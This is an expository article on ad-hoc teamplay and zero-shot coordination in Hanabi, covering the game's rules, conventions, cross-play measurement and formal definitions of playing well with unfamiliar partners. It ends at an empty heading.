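# Ad-hoc teamplay and its failure in Hanabi

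## Hanabi, self-play and the unfamiliar partner

Ad-hoc teamplay asks an agent to cooperate well with capable partners it has never met. Much of what researchers know about why this is hard comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as an AI benchmark and set two tasks: learning to play well with a team that has prepared together, and with strangers. Learning programs made good progress on the first task. On the second, agents that scored 20 points or more out of 25 with copies of themselves often scored close to zero with each other. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that ad-hoc teamplay itself fails in such a game because the policies that do well among copies overlap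 so little with those suited to coordination.

### The two-player game

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Both players hold five cards, and together they try to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player hints, discards or plays. A hint names one colour or rank in the partner's hand and points out every matching card. It uses one of eight hint tokens, which the players share. A discard throws a card away and regains a token, so the rules forbid it while all eight tokens are available. A player who plays puts a card on the table, possibly without knowing what it is. If the card is the next in its colour, it joins the stack, and a 5 also returns a token. Otherwise, the pair loses the card and one of its three lives. After a play or a discard, the player draws a replacement.

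The game ends when the pair completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn. Each card on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible. Careless discards can also make it impossible. For example, a pair that discards both green 2s can never play a higher green card, and so loses four possible points. Losing the third life is called bombing out, and under the published rules it reduces the score to zero.

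Hints are too scarce to convey everything the players need to know. A card has a colour and a rank, and a hint names only one of them, so a pair would need 50 hints to identify its 25 useful cards fully, one at a time. Bard and colleagues calculated that it can give at most 29. Eight tokens come with the game, and four come from completed stacks, since completing the fifth ends the game. The other 17 come from discarding cards the pair does not need. The deck contains 25 of these, but at least eight stay in the players' hands, because the players hold ten cards when the deck runs out and then have only one turn each.

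The shortage is milder than 29 against 50 suggests. One hint can touch several cards, and partial knowledge is often enough: at the start of the game any 1 is safe to play, whatever its colour. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to take hints only at face value. They still averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves. Agents with the same network architecture, trained by a method that lets actions carry further meanings, averaged 24.14. Strong teams gain those three or so points by reading more into an action than the rules specify.

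### Grounded information and convention

It is the second turn of a game, and no card is on the table yet. Ana has just hinted "green" and pointed at one of Ben's five cards. Ben can see that Ana holds no green card.

Ben knows from the rules alone that this card is green and that his other four are not. This is grounded information, because it would hold even if Ana had chosen her hint at random. Only a green 1 is safe to play, and three of the ten green cards are 1s, so on grounded information the play succeeds with probability 3/10.

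Now suppose that Ana and Ben both give colour hints only for cards that can be played immediately. Ben can then work out that he holds the green 1, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 100%. The hint and the cards are the same, so the difference comes from a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. A convention is one of several options that would have worked equally well. Ana and Ben could have agreed that a colour hint means "keep this card for later", in which case Ben would be wrong to play it.

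People rely heavily on such readings. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) took 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on the website hanab.live and calculated each card's chance of failing given only the hints and the visible cards. The average was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays failed. For the 484 plays where no hint had ever pointed at the card, the expected failure rate was 68.5% and the actual rate was 22.3%. This is good evidence that partners' choices conveyed more than their literal content, but weaker evidence of an agreed code, since a partner who merely tends to hint playable cards would also produce a gap. The players also belong to a community that publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

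Conventions are hard to change one at a time. If Ana hints "green" only when a green card is playable, Ben can also infer something when she doesn't hint about a green card. Bard and colleagues point out that how well a signal works depends on which other situations it is used in. A player who changes the meaning of one hint therefore also changes the meaning of several others, including what it means to withhold some hints.

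Human players can write their conventions down and teach them, but a learning program usually gets its conventions by accident. It plays both seats of the game repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever combination of hint and reply happens to earn points. A different random start can produce a different combination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe two agents trained separately with the same method. One used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other read the same hint as "play your second card".

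Each reading works when an agent plays with a copy of itself. When the two agents play together, the first gives a hint meant to make its partner discard a useless card, but the partner plays a different card instead. If that card does not come next in its colour, the pair loses a life, and three such mistakes end the game. Bard and colleagues found similar differences between agents with nearly equal scores. One used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card as safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to show which card to play. Cui and colleagues call these arbitrary arrangements "handshakes".

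### Policies, returns and the cross-play matrix

Some notation makes the failure measurable. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the chances of each action, for everything it has seen so far. In Hanabi that includes the partner's cards, the table and every earlier move. The shared return $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the score that a pair can expect when $\pi_1$ takes the first seat and $\pi_2$ the second. There is one return for both players, because they win or lose together. (The general definition adds up the rewards of each step and may discount later ones. For Hanabi results, one can read $J$ as the average final score over many shuffles.)

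Self-play training looks for the pair of policies that does best together:

$$(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) = \arg\max_{\pi_1,\, \pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The designer controls both sides of this maximisation, so any handshake is as good as any other provided that both sides have it. A best response solves a narrower problem. It holds the partner fixed and asks only for the policy that scores highest with that partner:

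$$BR(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

The best response to a mix of partners is the policy with the highest average return over that mix. In an optimal self-play pair, each policy is a best response to the other, since otherwise changing one of them could raise the score. This does not necessarily make either policy a best response to a third. A best response can also score poorly. Cui and colleagues trained an agent to respond as well as it could to a partner that chose legal moves at random, and the two averaged 0.03 points.

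Cross-play tests agents that were trained separately by pairing them with each other. The usual way to record it is a matrix, in which the row gives the agent in the first seat and the column gives the agent in the second. Here is one for three agents, with invented numbers:

| First seat | A in second seat | B in second seat | C in second seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 3 | 19 |
| B | 1 | 23 | 2 |
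| C | 18 | 5 | 22 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and its mean is (24 + 23 + 22) / 3 = 23. The six other cells hold the cross-play scores, and their mean is (3 + 19 + 1 + 2 + 18 + 5) / 6 = 8. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out both means formally for $S$ agents. Writing $J_{ij}$ for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, they are

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii}, \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}.$$

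The difference between them, 15 points in the example, shows how much the agents depend on a familiar partner. Each pair appears twice because whoever moves first faces different decisions. A pair's cross-play score is the average of the two seatings, so A and B get (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

No pair in the example scores close to the cross-play mean of 8. A and C score a tolerable 18.5 together, while B scores poorly with both. B is also strong in self-play, so self-play scores alone would not have revealed the problem. With only three agents, B is in four of the six off-diagonal cells, and leaving it out would raise the cross-play mean from 8 to 18.5. Real matrices have this problem too. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters, and they warn that a few weak training runs can distort the average when every agent plays every other. Hu and colleagues'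 Other-Play paper reports the cross-play mean both for all their agents and without the worst one. A reader who has only the mean should at least check how many agents it includes.

### Why self-play is safe in chess and unsafe in Hanabi

Self-play has been very successful in chess and Go, but in cooperative games it tends, for mathematical reasons, to produce agents that play well only with their own training partners. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe this contrast in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*.

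Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side gains what the other loses. An equilibrium in such a game is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected payoff, $v$. Suppose that two laboratories run self-play separately and reach different equilibria, $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ and $(\sigma_1', \sigma_2')$. If the first laboratory's $\sigma_1$ then plays the second laboratory's $\sigma_2'$, the expected payoff is still exactly $v$, because $\sigma_1$ secures at least $v$ against any opponent and $\sigma_2'$ holds any opponent to at most $v$. Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable. Self-play that reaches an equilibrium prepares an agent for any opponent, since an opponent who plays something worse than an equilibrium strategy cannot lower the agent's expected payoff below its equilibrium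 value and may increase it.

Both parts of that argument require an opponent whose interests are opposed to the player's. In Hanabi the players share a score that they both want to be high, and neither player's policy can guarantee a minimum. A partner that keeps playing unplayable cards will lose all three lives whatever its teammate does. Suppose that, in the matrix above, neither A nor B could score higher with a copy of itself by changing its own policy. Then A with A and B with B would both be equilibria, worth 24 and 23 points, but A with B would score 2.

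Cooperative games can have bad equilibria. Bard and colleagues describe one in which players do not intentionally communicate and ignore whatever their partners tell them. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because any signal would be ignored and there are no signals to interpret. Self-play can get stuck at poor solutions of this kind, and much research has gone into helping it escape them. But even if training produced a pair that scores 25 whenever the shuffle allows, we still wouldn't know which of many equally good pairs it had found.

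### Two ways to count a lost game

Papers differ in how they score a Hanabi game when the team bombs out, so anyone comparing scores has to check which rule each paper uses. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and record zero, as do the *Off-Belief Learning* experiments and Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark. Much of the research before 2019 let the team keep the points it had already earned. Hu and colleagues did the same when they tested their Other-Play agents with people, because they thought this rule suited first meetings better. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, also keeps the points. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that handle images and text, gives results under both rules, as a "standard return" and a "firework return".

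The choice matters little for a team of copies that rarely bombs out. For strangers it can reverse a ranking. Fukushima and colleagues scored the same games both ways:

| Who played | Mean score, bombed-out games count zero | Mean score, points kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| People with a program | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Under the first rule, people paired with a program do clearly worse than programs paired with each other. Under the second, they do about as well, and the lead of 0.4 points is within the margin of error. The results differ because 57.4% of the games between people and programs ended in a bomb-out, compared with 26.0% of the games between programs.

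The difference between the two averages is the bomb-out rate multiplied by the mean number of points on the table when the players lose their third life. For people playing with programs, the difference is 4.9 points, which implies that failed games had about 8.5 points on the table on average. If a paper reports only one average and no bomb-out rate, readers cannot convert it to the other or tell whether the agents misunderstood each other or just played slowly and safely.

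## Stating which partners the agent must work with

The return $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ depends on two policies, and the builder of an ad-hoc player controls only one of them. "Plays well with strangers" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify where the strangers come from. Researchers have done this in three main ways. The first takes a pool of capable agents as given and replaces one of them with the new agent. The second also uses a pool, but lets the agent study its partner first. The third, zero-shot coordination, assumes that the partner's designer is working on the same problem by the same method. An agent can get the best possible score on one of these tests and zero on another.

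### Replacing one member of a capable team

Much of the field starts from a challenge that Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) put to AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, which was to create an agent that cooperates well with unknown teammates on tasks to which each teammate can contribute. They had in mind rescue robots from different makers at the same earthquake site, or a new program that has to work with old ones nobody can alter. In such cases, the builder can improve only the new agent.

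That last condition needs a definition, because no agent can do well with a partner that ruins every game. Let $A$ be the pool of possible teammates, $D$ the set of tasks, and $s(B, d)$ the score of a team $B$ on a task $d$. Stone and colleagues call an agent competent if it belongs to some team, drawn from the pool, whose expected score reaches a threshold $s_{\min}$:

$$\forall a \in A,\ \forall d \in D,\ \exists B \subset A \ \text{ such that } \ a \in B \ \text{ and } \ \mathbb{E}[s(B, d)] \ge s_{\min}.$$

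Two-player Hanabi has only one task, and a team is a pair, so every agent in the pool must have at least one partner there with whom it averages $s_{\min}$ or more. This condition is weak because one good partner is enough, however badly the agent does with all the others. A self-play agent with a private code meets it if the pool contains a second agent that uses the same code.

To compare two candidates, $a_0$ and $a_1$, the tester does the following:

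1. Sample a task from $D$.
2. Draw a random team of two or more agents from the pool, accepting only teams whose expected score is at least $s_{\min}$.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put $a_0$ in the empty place, run the task and add the score to $a_0$'s total. Do the same for $a_1$ with the same remaining teammates.
5. Repeat many times. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc team player for this pool and these tasks.

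The candidates may know the game and the pool, but not which teammates they currently have. The pool can be infinite and defined only by limits on what a teammate can be like, such as a top speed of two metres per second.

This example applies the procedure to an invented Hanabi pool of four agents. L1 and L2 follow one convention, and R1 and R2 follow another. Pairs that share a convention average 23 points, and pairs with different conventions average 2. The threshold $s_{\min}$ is 20. All four agents are competent, since each averages 23 with one partner. Of the six pairs, only L1 with L2 and R1 with R2 reach the threshold. The tester draws each of these two pairs half the time and replaces one member with the candidate, so the candidate plays half its games with an L partner and half with an R partner.

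A specialist that plays convention L averages (23 + 2) / 2 = 12.5. A cautious candidate that avoids both conventions and scores 15 with everyone beats the specialist by 2.5 points, even though its self-play score is lower than that of any of the four agents in the pool. If the pool also contains two agents that play a third convention, the specialist's average falls to (23 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 9, while the cautious candidate still averages 15. With $m$ equally common conventions, the specialist averages $2 + 21/m$, which approaches 2 as $m$ grows.

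### Any partner, or the average partner

Stone and colleagues write that a successful agent "must perform well with any set of teammates" it meets. However, their procedure adds up scores over random draws, which amounts to averaging over a chosen pool of teammates. An agent can therefore fail completely with a tenth of the pool and still score highest.

Later papers specify the partners in different ways. Cui and colleagues describe the goal as doing well with any self-play policy that performs well, and this is the version they say fails in Hanabi. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) treats ad hoc teamwork as finding a best response to a distribution of teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for this research, defines the objective as the mean return over a set of unseen teammates, weighted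 equally.

An average depends on how the tester assembles and samples the pool. Adding a third L agent to the original four gives three capable L pairs and one capable R pair, so Stone's procedure gives the candidate an L partner three times out of four. The specialist then averages 0.75 × 23 + 0.25 × 2 = 17.75 and beats the cautious candidate. But if the tester pairs the candidate equally often with each of the five agents, the specialist averages (3 × 23 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 14.6 and loses. Anyone reporting an average should therefore give the sampling weights as well as the pool's members.

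For a builder who really means "any", there are two stricter measures. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use the worst-case score and the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best score anyone could get with the same partner. For a policy $\pi$ and partners $p$ from a given set, these are

$$U_{\min}(\pi) = \min_{p} J(\pi, p), \qquad R_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{p}\, \big[ J(BR(p), p) - J(\pi, p) \big].$$

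If 23 is the best possible score with every agent in the example, the specialist has a worst-case score of 2 and a worst-case regret of 21. The cautious candidate does better on both measures, with 15 and 8, regardless of which candidate has the higher average.

If the pool contains a hopeless partner, such as the random player with whom even Cui and colleagues' best response scored almost nothing, every agent's worst-case score is close to zero and no longer separates good agents from bad ones. Regret still separates them, because no agent can lose much by playing badly with a partner who makes success impossible. The largest regrets come from partners with whom a better score was available. The competence condition avoids the problem by keeping the random player out of the pool. Villin and colleagues recommend the worst-case score where falling below some level is unacceptable, as in surgery,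 and regret where the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible.

An agent that must work with any partner is trained differently from one that must work well on average. For good average performance, the builder estimates how common each kind of partner is and trains a best response to that mix, which is guaranteed to be best only for that mix. For the worst case, Villin and colleagues train the agent against an adversary that keeps shifting the mix towards the partners the current policy does worst with. The resulting policy's score on the worst mix is a guaranteed minimum for every mix of the same partners.

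Sometimes the safest policy is to choose at random. If the cautious candidate scored only 12 with everyone, an agent that tossed a coin before each game to decide whether to play L or R would do better in the worst case, because it would expect 12.5 points with either kind of partner. Neither policy is safe with a partner whose convention was missing from the training pool.

### Watching the partner first

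Bard and colleagues wanted a Hanabi test in which an agent could learn something about its partner before playing. They proposed a pool of partner agents that the agent being tested never meets in training. The pool should contain varied strategies, either written by hand or learned in self-play. In each trial, the tested agent sees ten games that its partner's team played among themselves. It then takes a random seat and plays one game with that partner, after which the tester wipes the tested agent's memory.

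Bard and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each held-out team, with at least 100 different sets of sample games. They also recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation, each team's self-play score as a baseline, and a cross-play matrix to show how varied the pool is. In games with more than two players, copies of a single agent fill all the other seats, so that the team doesn't fail because the candidate's partners are incompatible with each other.

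Ten warm-up games with the partner, instead of sample games, would make the test harder. The sample games are more informative because they show the partner's signals working with someone who understands them, so the test focuses on whether the candidate can recognise what a partner intends.

A candidate that knows both conventions can now do much better than the cautious one. Suppose a characteristic move appears in 80% of games between L agents and 20% of games between R agents, and the two conventions are equally common. If the move appears in six of the ten sample games, the odds in favour of L are $(0.8/0.2)^{6-4} = 16$ to 1. Playing L then averages (16 × 23 + 2) / 17 ≈ 21.8 points, compared with 15 for playing cautiously. If the move appears in eight games, the odds are 4,096 to 1.

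The design that suits this test is a collection of policies plus a way of telling which one fits the partner. Stone and colleagues had already described the ideal ad hoc player similarly, as a toolbox with a method for classifying teammates. This design is weak when a held-out partner uses a convention that none of the policies match, because the agent must then learn the convention within ten games rather than just recognise it.

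Bard and colleagues' near-zero scores between separately trained agents show that the agents' fixed policies were incompatible. Neither of the two types of learning agent they paired used sample games, so the scores weren't a failure at this task and are little evidence of how well a program can learn by watching.

The candidate might instead keep learning while it plays. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measure this with adaptation regret, the total number of points lost while agent $i$ gets used to a fixed partner $j$ over $T$ games:

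$$R_T(i, j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\Big].$$

Here $C_{ij}^t$ is the score in game $t$, and $C_j^*$ is an upper limit on the score with partner $j$. Nekoei and colleagues set this limit to 25, the maximum score in Hanabi, but the score of a best response to that partner would also work.

With an R partner whose limit is 23, the cautious candidate loses 8 points in every game. An L specialist that scores 2 in each of the $n$ games it needs to learn convention R, and 23 after that, loses $21n$ points in total. Its total score overtakes the cautious candidate's after about $2.6n$ games. If $n$ is 10, that happens in the 27th game, which might be acceptable to a regular partner. Nekoei and colleagues found that existing learning methods needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by a different method. At that speed, only the score at first meeting matters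 to a human partner.

### Partners built for the same purpose

In the tests so far, somebody else designs the partners. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who separately build agents for games they cannot foresee, and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Their example is self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic.

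A learning rule takes a game and produces a policy for each seat. The designers agree on one rule, and each runs it independently. Each designer then keeps the policy for one seat, and these agents play together once. The designers are not allowed to coordinate on the policies. They also have no shared labels for actions or observations, so in Hanabi they could not agree to give green hints a special meaning.

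Hu and colleagues name two differences from ad hoc teamwork. Their agents have no time to update a policy after training, and they need to play well only with partners that are also built for first meetings. The second difference changes what the designers can optimise. Let $P$ be a distribution of partners and $\mathcal{L}$ a learning rule whose separate runs produce policy pairs $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The two objectives are

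$$\text{ad-hoc teamplay, on average:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\,[J(\pi, p)], \qquad \text{zero-shot coordination:}\quad \max_{\mathcal{L}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \pi' \sim \mathcal{L}}\,[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2)].$$

The designer cannot change $P$ in ad-hoc teamplay, but in zero-shot coordination a new learning rule changes both players, so the designers can choose one that steers them away from conventions a stranger could not guess.

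A small game from the same paper shows how much the choice of partners can change what an agent should do. Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, but which one varies between training runs. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent trained for a population of such partners will also choose among the nine, so it matches its partner one time in nine and earns 0.11 points on average. Two agents designed for zero-shot coordination both pull the 0.9 lever, the only one they can single out without labels, and earn 0.9 points every time.

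Both agents fail if they swap tests. The agent that pulls the 0.9 lever earns nothing with any of the self-play partners, and the ad hoc agent earns nothing with a partner that pulls the 0.9 lever. Each agent is the right choice for the partners specified in its own test, so neither failure is due to a design fault.

A "zero-shot" agent can still respond to its partner's behaviour. Even with a fixed policy, it can react to a surprising move later in the same game, but, as Cui and colleagues put it, any adaptation has to take place within the episode. Learning from earlier games with the partner is called few-shot coordination. *CooT* (2025) addresses this setting with an agent that adapts from a few previous games without changing its network's weights.

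Researchers usually run one program several times with different random seeds instead of having several teams implement a learning rule independently. Wolski and colleagues tested this shortcut using Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. They created 22 versions of the program by varying its network and training settings, and discarded the 11 that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Agents from the same version then averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The similar scores support the usual practice for one rule in one game. However, one team wrote all the versions, and separate teams working from a written description might differ in ways that this team did not think to vary.

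The term "zero-shot coordination" is also now used more loosely. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that later work extended it to partners trained by other methods and to people, which brings it close to Stone's problem. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent has the same reward. That fits the looser use better than the original one, because the survey assumes no prior coordination, whereas Hu and colleagues' designers agree on a learning rule in advance. Treutlein and colleagues object to the original definition on separate, formal grounds. A paper's title is therefore a poor guide to which requirement it tests, so the reader has to check how the authors obtained the partners.

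The table gives each version in its original form.

| | Stone and colleagues | Bard and colleagues | Zero-shot coordination (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the partners are | Members of capable teams from a chosen pool | Held-out agents with varied strategies | Agents from separate runs of the agreed learning rule |
| What the agent may know | The game and the pool, but not which teammates it has | The game, and ten sample games of the partner's team | The game and the learning rule, with no shared labels |
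| Whether it may adapt | Yes, while working with the team | Yes, from the sample games and during the one game that follows | Only within the game, using a policy fixed in advance |
| What counts as success | A higher total than a rival candidate over many random draws | A high mean over at least 1,000 single games per held-out team, read against that team's self-play score | A high mean score in cross-play |

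## Why good players may be impossible partners

An agent that suits one kind of partner can score nothing with another, as the lever game showed. This may suggest that agents should be tested with the kinds of partners they are expected to meet. Cui and colleagues go further, arguing that ad-hoc teamplay is the wrong goal in games such as Hanabi because the possible partners include many good players with whom a stranger has hardly any chance of doing well.

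They criticize ad-hoc teamplay for aiming to do well with *any* self-play (SP) policy that performs well. They say Hanabi shows that this aim fails in games where "good SP policies" have "little overlap" with the policies that suit coordination. They therefore kept self-play policies out of their own ad-hoc experiments and chose partners that an agent could meaningfully coordinate with.

The paper defines neither group of policies and does not measure how much they overlap. Its experiments cannot settle the question because they leave out the partners in dispute. Cui and colleagues had only the earlier finding that self-play agents from separate training runs do badly together, which is weaker than the claim they needed.

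### The argument, premise by premise

Let $s$ be the score that makes a player good and $c$ the score that makes a partnership successful. The good players are the policies that reach $s$ with a copy of themselves:

$$G_s = \{\pi : J(\pi, \pi) \ge s\}.$$

"Suitable for coordination" needs more interpretation. One reasonable reading is that separate designers could arrive at the policy without arranging it. As in zero-shot coordination, they share a learning rule $\mathcal{L}$ but no labels, so the rule must treat interchangeable options alike. A policy qualifies if some such rule can produce it and it averages at least $c$ with whatever a second run of the rule produces:

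$$A_c = \{\pi : \text{some } \mathcal{L} \text{ can produce } \pi \text{ and } \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \mathcal{L}}[J(\pi, \pi')] \ge c\}.$$

With these two sets, the criticism becomes:

1. Ad-hoc teamplay requires an agent to average at least $c$ with every policy in $G_s$.
2. $G_s$ contains $k \ge 2$ policies that are mutually incompatible, meaning that no single policy averages $c$ or more with two of them.
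3. The builder has to settle on one policy without knowing the partner.
4. Therefore the agent fails with at least $k - 1$ of these partners, and nobody can meet the requirement.
5. Few policies in $G_s$ also belong to $A_c$.
6. Therefore most failures come from partners that no separate designer could have matched, and a fair test should draw its partners from $A_c$.

Incompatible partners and a commitment made in advance are enough to prove the requirement impossible. The small overlap is not needed for the proof, but it is the reason the remedy is to replace the partners instead of improving the agent.

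A small overlap does imply poor cross-play. Self-play is itself a learning rule that needs no shared labels, so any self-play policy that averages at least $c$ with policies from other self-play runs belongs to $A_c$ by definition. Self-play policies outside $A_c$ must therefore average less than $c$ with those partners.

But poor cross-play does not imply incompatibility in the sense of premise 2. Two partners may fail with each other and still both succeed with a third player. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a set of policies and allows the sets to overlap, because one policy may be able to follow several conventions. In one of its examples each convention is a language, so a bilingual player would belong to two sets. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) points out that low cross-play scores can also come from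 brittle policies that fail at the slightest deviation from self-play, or from players that sabotage the game.

### At most one partner in k

Suppose that the $k$ incompatible partners $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are equally common. For any policy $\pi$, at most one of the inequalities $J(\pi, p_i) \ge c$ can hold. The share of partners with whom the agent succeeds is therefore

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\#\{i : J(\pi, p_i) \ge c\} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k},$$

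and there is always at least one partner with whom it fails.

Treutlein and colleagues describe a case with $k = 2$. Two robots on a collision course can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Robots trained by self-play learn to swerve to one particular side, so they crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run. If swerving were the only option, no policy could be safe with both left-swerving and right-swerving partners. But if slowing down avoids a robot that swerves either way, one policy works with both kinds of partner, even though they crash into each other.

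Choosing a policy at random before each game does not raise the average success rate. If the agent plays the right policy for partner $i$ with probability $w_i$, its average chance of success over the pool is $(w_1 + \dots + w_k)/k$, which is again $1/k$. Choosing uniformly only spreads the failures evenly, giving the agent a $1/k$ chance of success with each partner.

In Hanabi, $k$ could be large. The five colours are interchangeable, and Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling a game's symmetric parts in the same way for both players leaves their expected score unchanged. Five colours can be ordered in $5! = 120$ ways, so a good policy that gives each colour a private meaning can have up to 120 versions with the same expected score in self-play. Some of these versions may still be compatible with each other, because they may agree about most situations.

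The bound limits the number of successes, not the number of points. With five partners, a maximum score of 25 and a success threshold of 20, an agent that scores 25 with one partner and just under 20 with the other four could average almost (25 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 21 points. If the threshold were 19, the same agent might succeed with all five. Whether a set of partners counts as incompatible therefore depends on the threshold $c$, and the argument is strongest in games where a misunderstanding loses all the points.

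### Ten levers, one round

Hu and colleagues' lever game has nine levers worth 1.0 and one worth 0.9. It is the extreme case because players who choose different levers score nothing.

An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability $q$, and otherwise one of the nine, averages $(1 - q)/9$ with a random self-play partner. The best choice is $q = 0$, which averages 1/9, or about 0.11. No agent can do better, because it sees nothing before it chooses.

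| The agent's policy | With a copy of itself | With a random self-play partner | With a partner that pulls the odd lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 1.0 lever | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| A random 1.0 lever each game | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always the odd lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Two agents that both pull the odd lever earn 8.1 times as much as an agent that plays a best response to self-play partners. Treutlein and colleagues expect the best-responding agent to choose among the other nine levers at random, with equal probability. Always pulling the same one of the nine would give the same average, but the agent would earn nothing with eight of the nine possible partners.

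If a good player is one that earns 1.0 with its copy, $G_s$ consists of the nine policies that each always pull one particular 1.0 lever. $G_s$ and $A_c$ have no policy in common for any threshold above 1/9, because a rule without labels must give all nine levers the same probability, so a second run matches a given lever at most one time in nine. The policy of always pulling the odd lever is in $A_c$ for thresholds up to 0.9.

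The odd lever could pay far less and the result would be the same. Say that it pays $x$, and that both designers' agents pull it with probability $q$ and spread the rest evenly. Together they average

$$x q^2 + \frac{(1 - q)^2}{9}.$$

This function is convex in $q$, so its maximum is either $x$, if they always pull the odd lever, or 1/9, if they never do. Strangers should therefore agree on the odd lever whenever it pays more than 1/9. That holds even at $x = 0.2$, where a self-play pair earns five times as much. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a signalling game with the same structure, in which either of two incompatible conventions earns 10 and the safe option earns 5.

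Whether the overlap is empty depends on the score a builder requires of a good player. At $s = 0.9$ the odd lever also qualifies, so one of the ten fixed choices is in both sets. Hu and colleagues note that it is the one policy that algorithms optimising self-play would never choose. "Good SP policies" can therefore mean policies that score well with their copies, or policies that self-play training finds. In the first sense, Hanabi has some overlap, since the K-level paper reports agents that average more than 23 points both with copies and with separately trained versions. In the second sense, the overlap could be close to nothing. Calling the overlap "little" also requires a way of counting policies, and it makes sense to weight each one by how often a builder would encounter it.

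The lever game's result also depends on the levers having no labels. Treutlein and colleagues recall the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York City and have to guess where to meet, which people solve with knowledge from outside the problem. If both lever players saw the levers in a row and both thought of the leftmost, they could earn 1.0, and a good self-play policy would also be one that strangers can agree on. The lever game proves that good self-play policies and policies strangers can agree on can be disjoint sets, but whether they are in a given game depends on what knowledge the designers share.

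Treutlein and colleagues use the example to make a more careful point than Cui and colleagues do. They warn that the members of an ad hoc team may be "ill-suited for coordination", for instance if they were trained through self-play. Even a perfect response to such partners earns only 0.11, because the partners' policies are fixed and exclude the better agreement. This argument holds whenever the pool consists of incompatible self-play policies, and it doesn't depend on the word "any" or on a claim about Hanabi.

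### When the requirement is an average

Under an averaging test such as Stone's, the limit of $1/k$ applies only if the incompatible conventions are equally common. If a share $q_i$ of the partners follows convention $i$, a policy that follows the most common convention succeeds with a share $\max_i q_i$ of them. For example, if 80% of self-play programs pull the first lever because their software breaks ties that way, pulling that lever earns 0.8 on average, and ad-hoc teamplay looks quite feasible.

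Training does produce such lopsided pools. Cui, Lupu and colleagues cite earlier work in which biases in the training method or the game repeatedly led learning agents to the same solution. Whether the builder may exploit that depends on who the partners will be. Sriraman and colleagues warn that people may favour different conventions from those that learning programs find most often. Their training gives equal weight to every convention they discover.

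A mixed pool can also make the agreeable policy the best response. Let a share $\lambda$ of lever partners pull the odd lever, while the rest are self-play agents spread evenly over the nine. The odd lever earns $0.9\lambda$ and any of the others earns $(1 - \lambda)/9$. The two are equal at

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{9.1} \approx 0.11.$$

If more than about 11% of partners come from designers who considered play with strangers, an agent trained to maximize its average score across partners should pull the odd lever, even though it will score zero with everyone else. The requirement to do well on average leads to this choice, so nobody has to declare the self-play partners unsuitable.

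### When the agent can find out who its partner is

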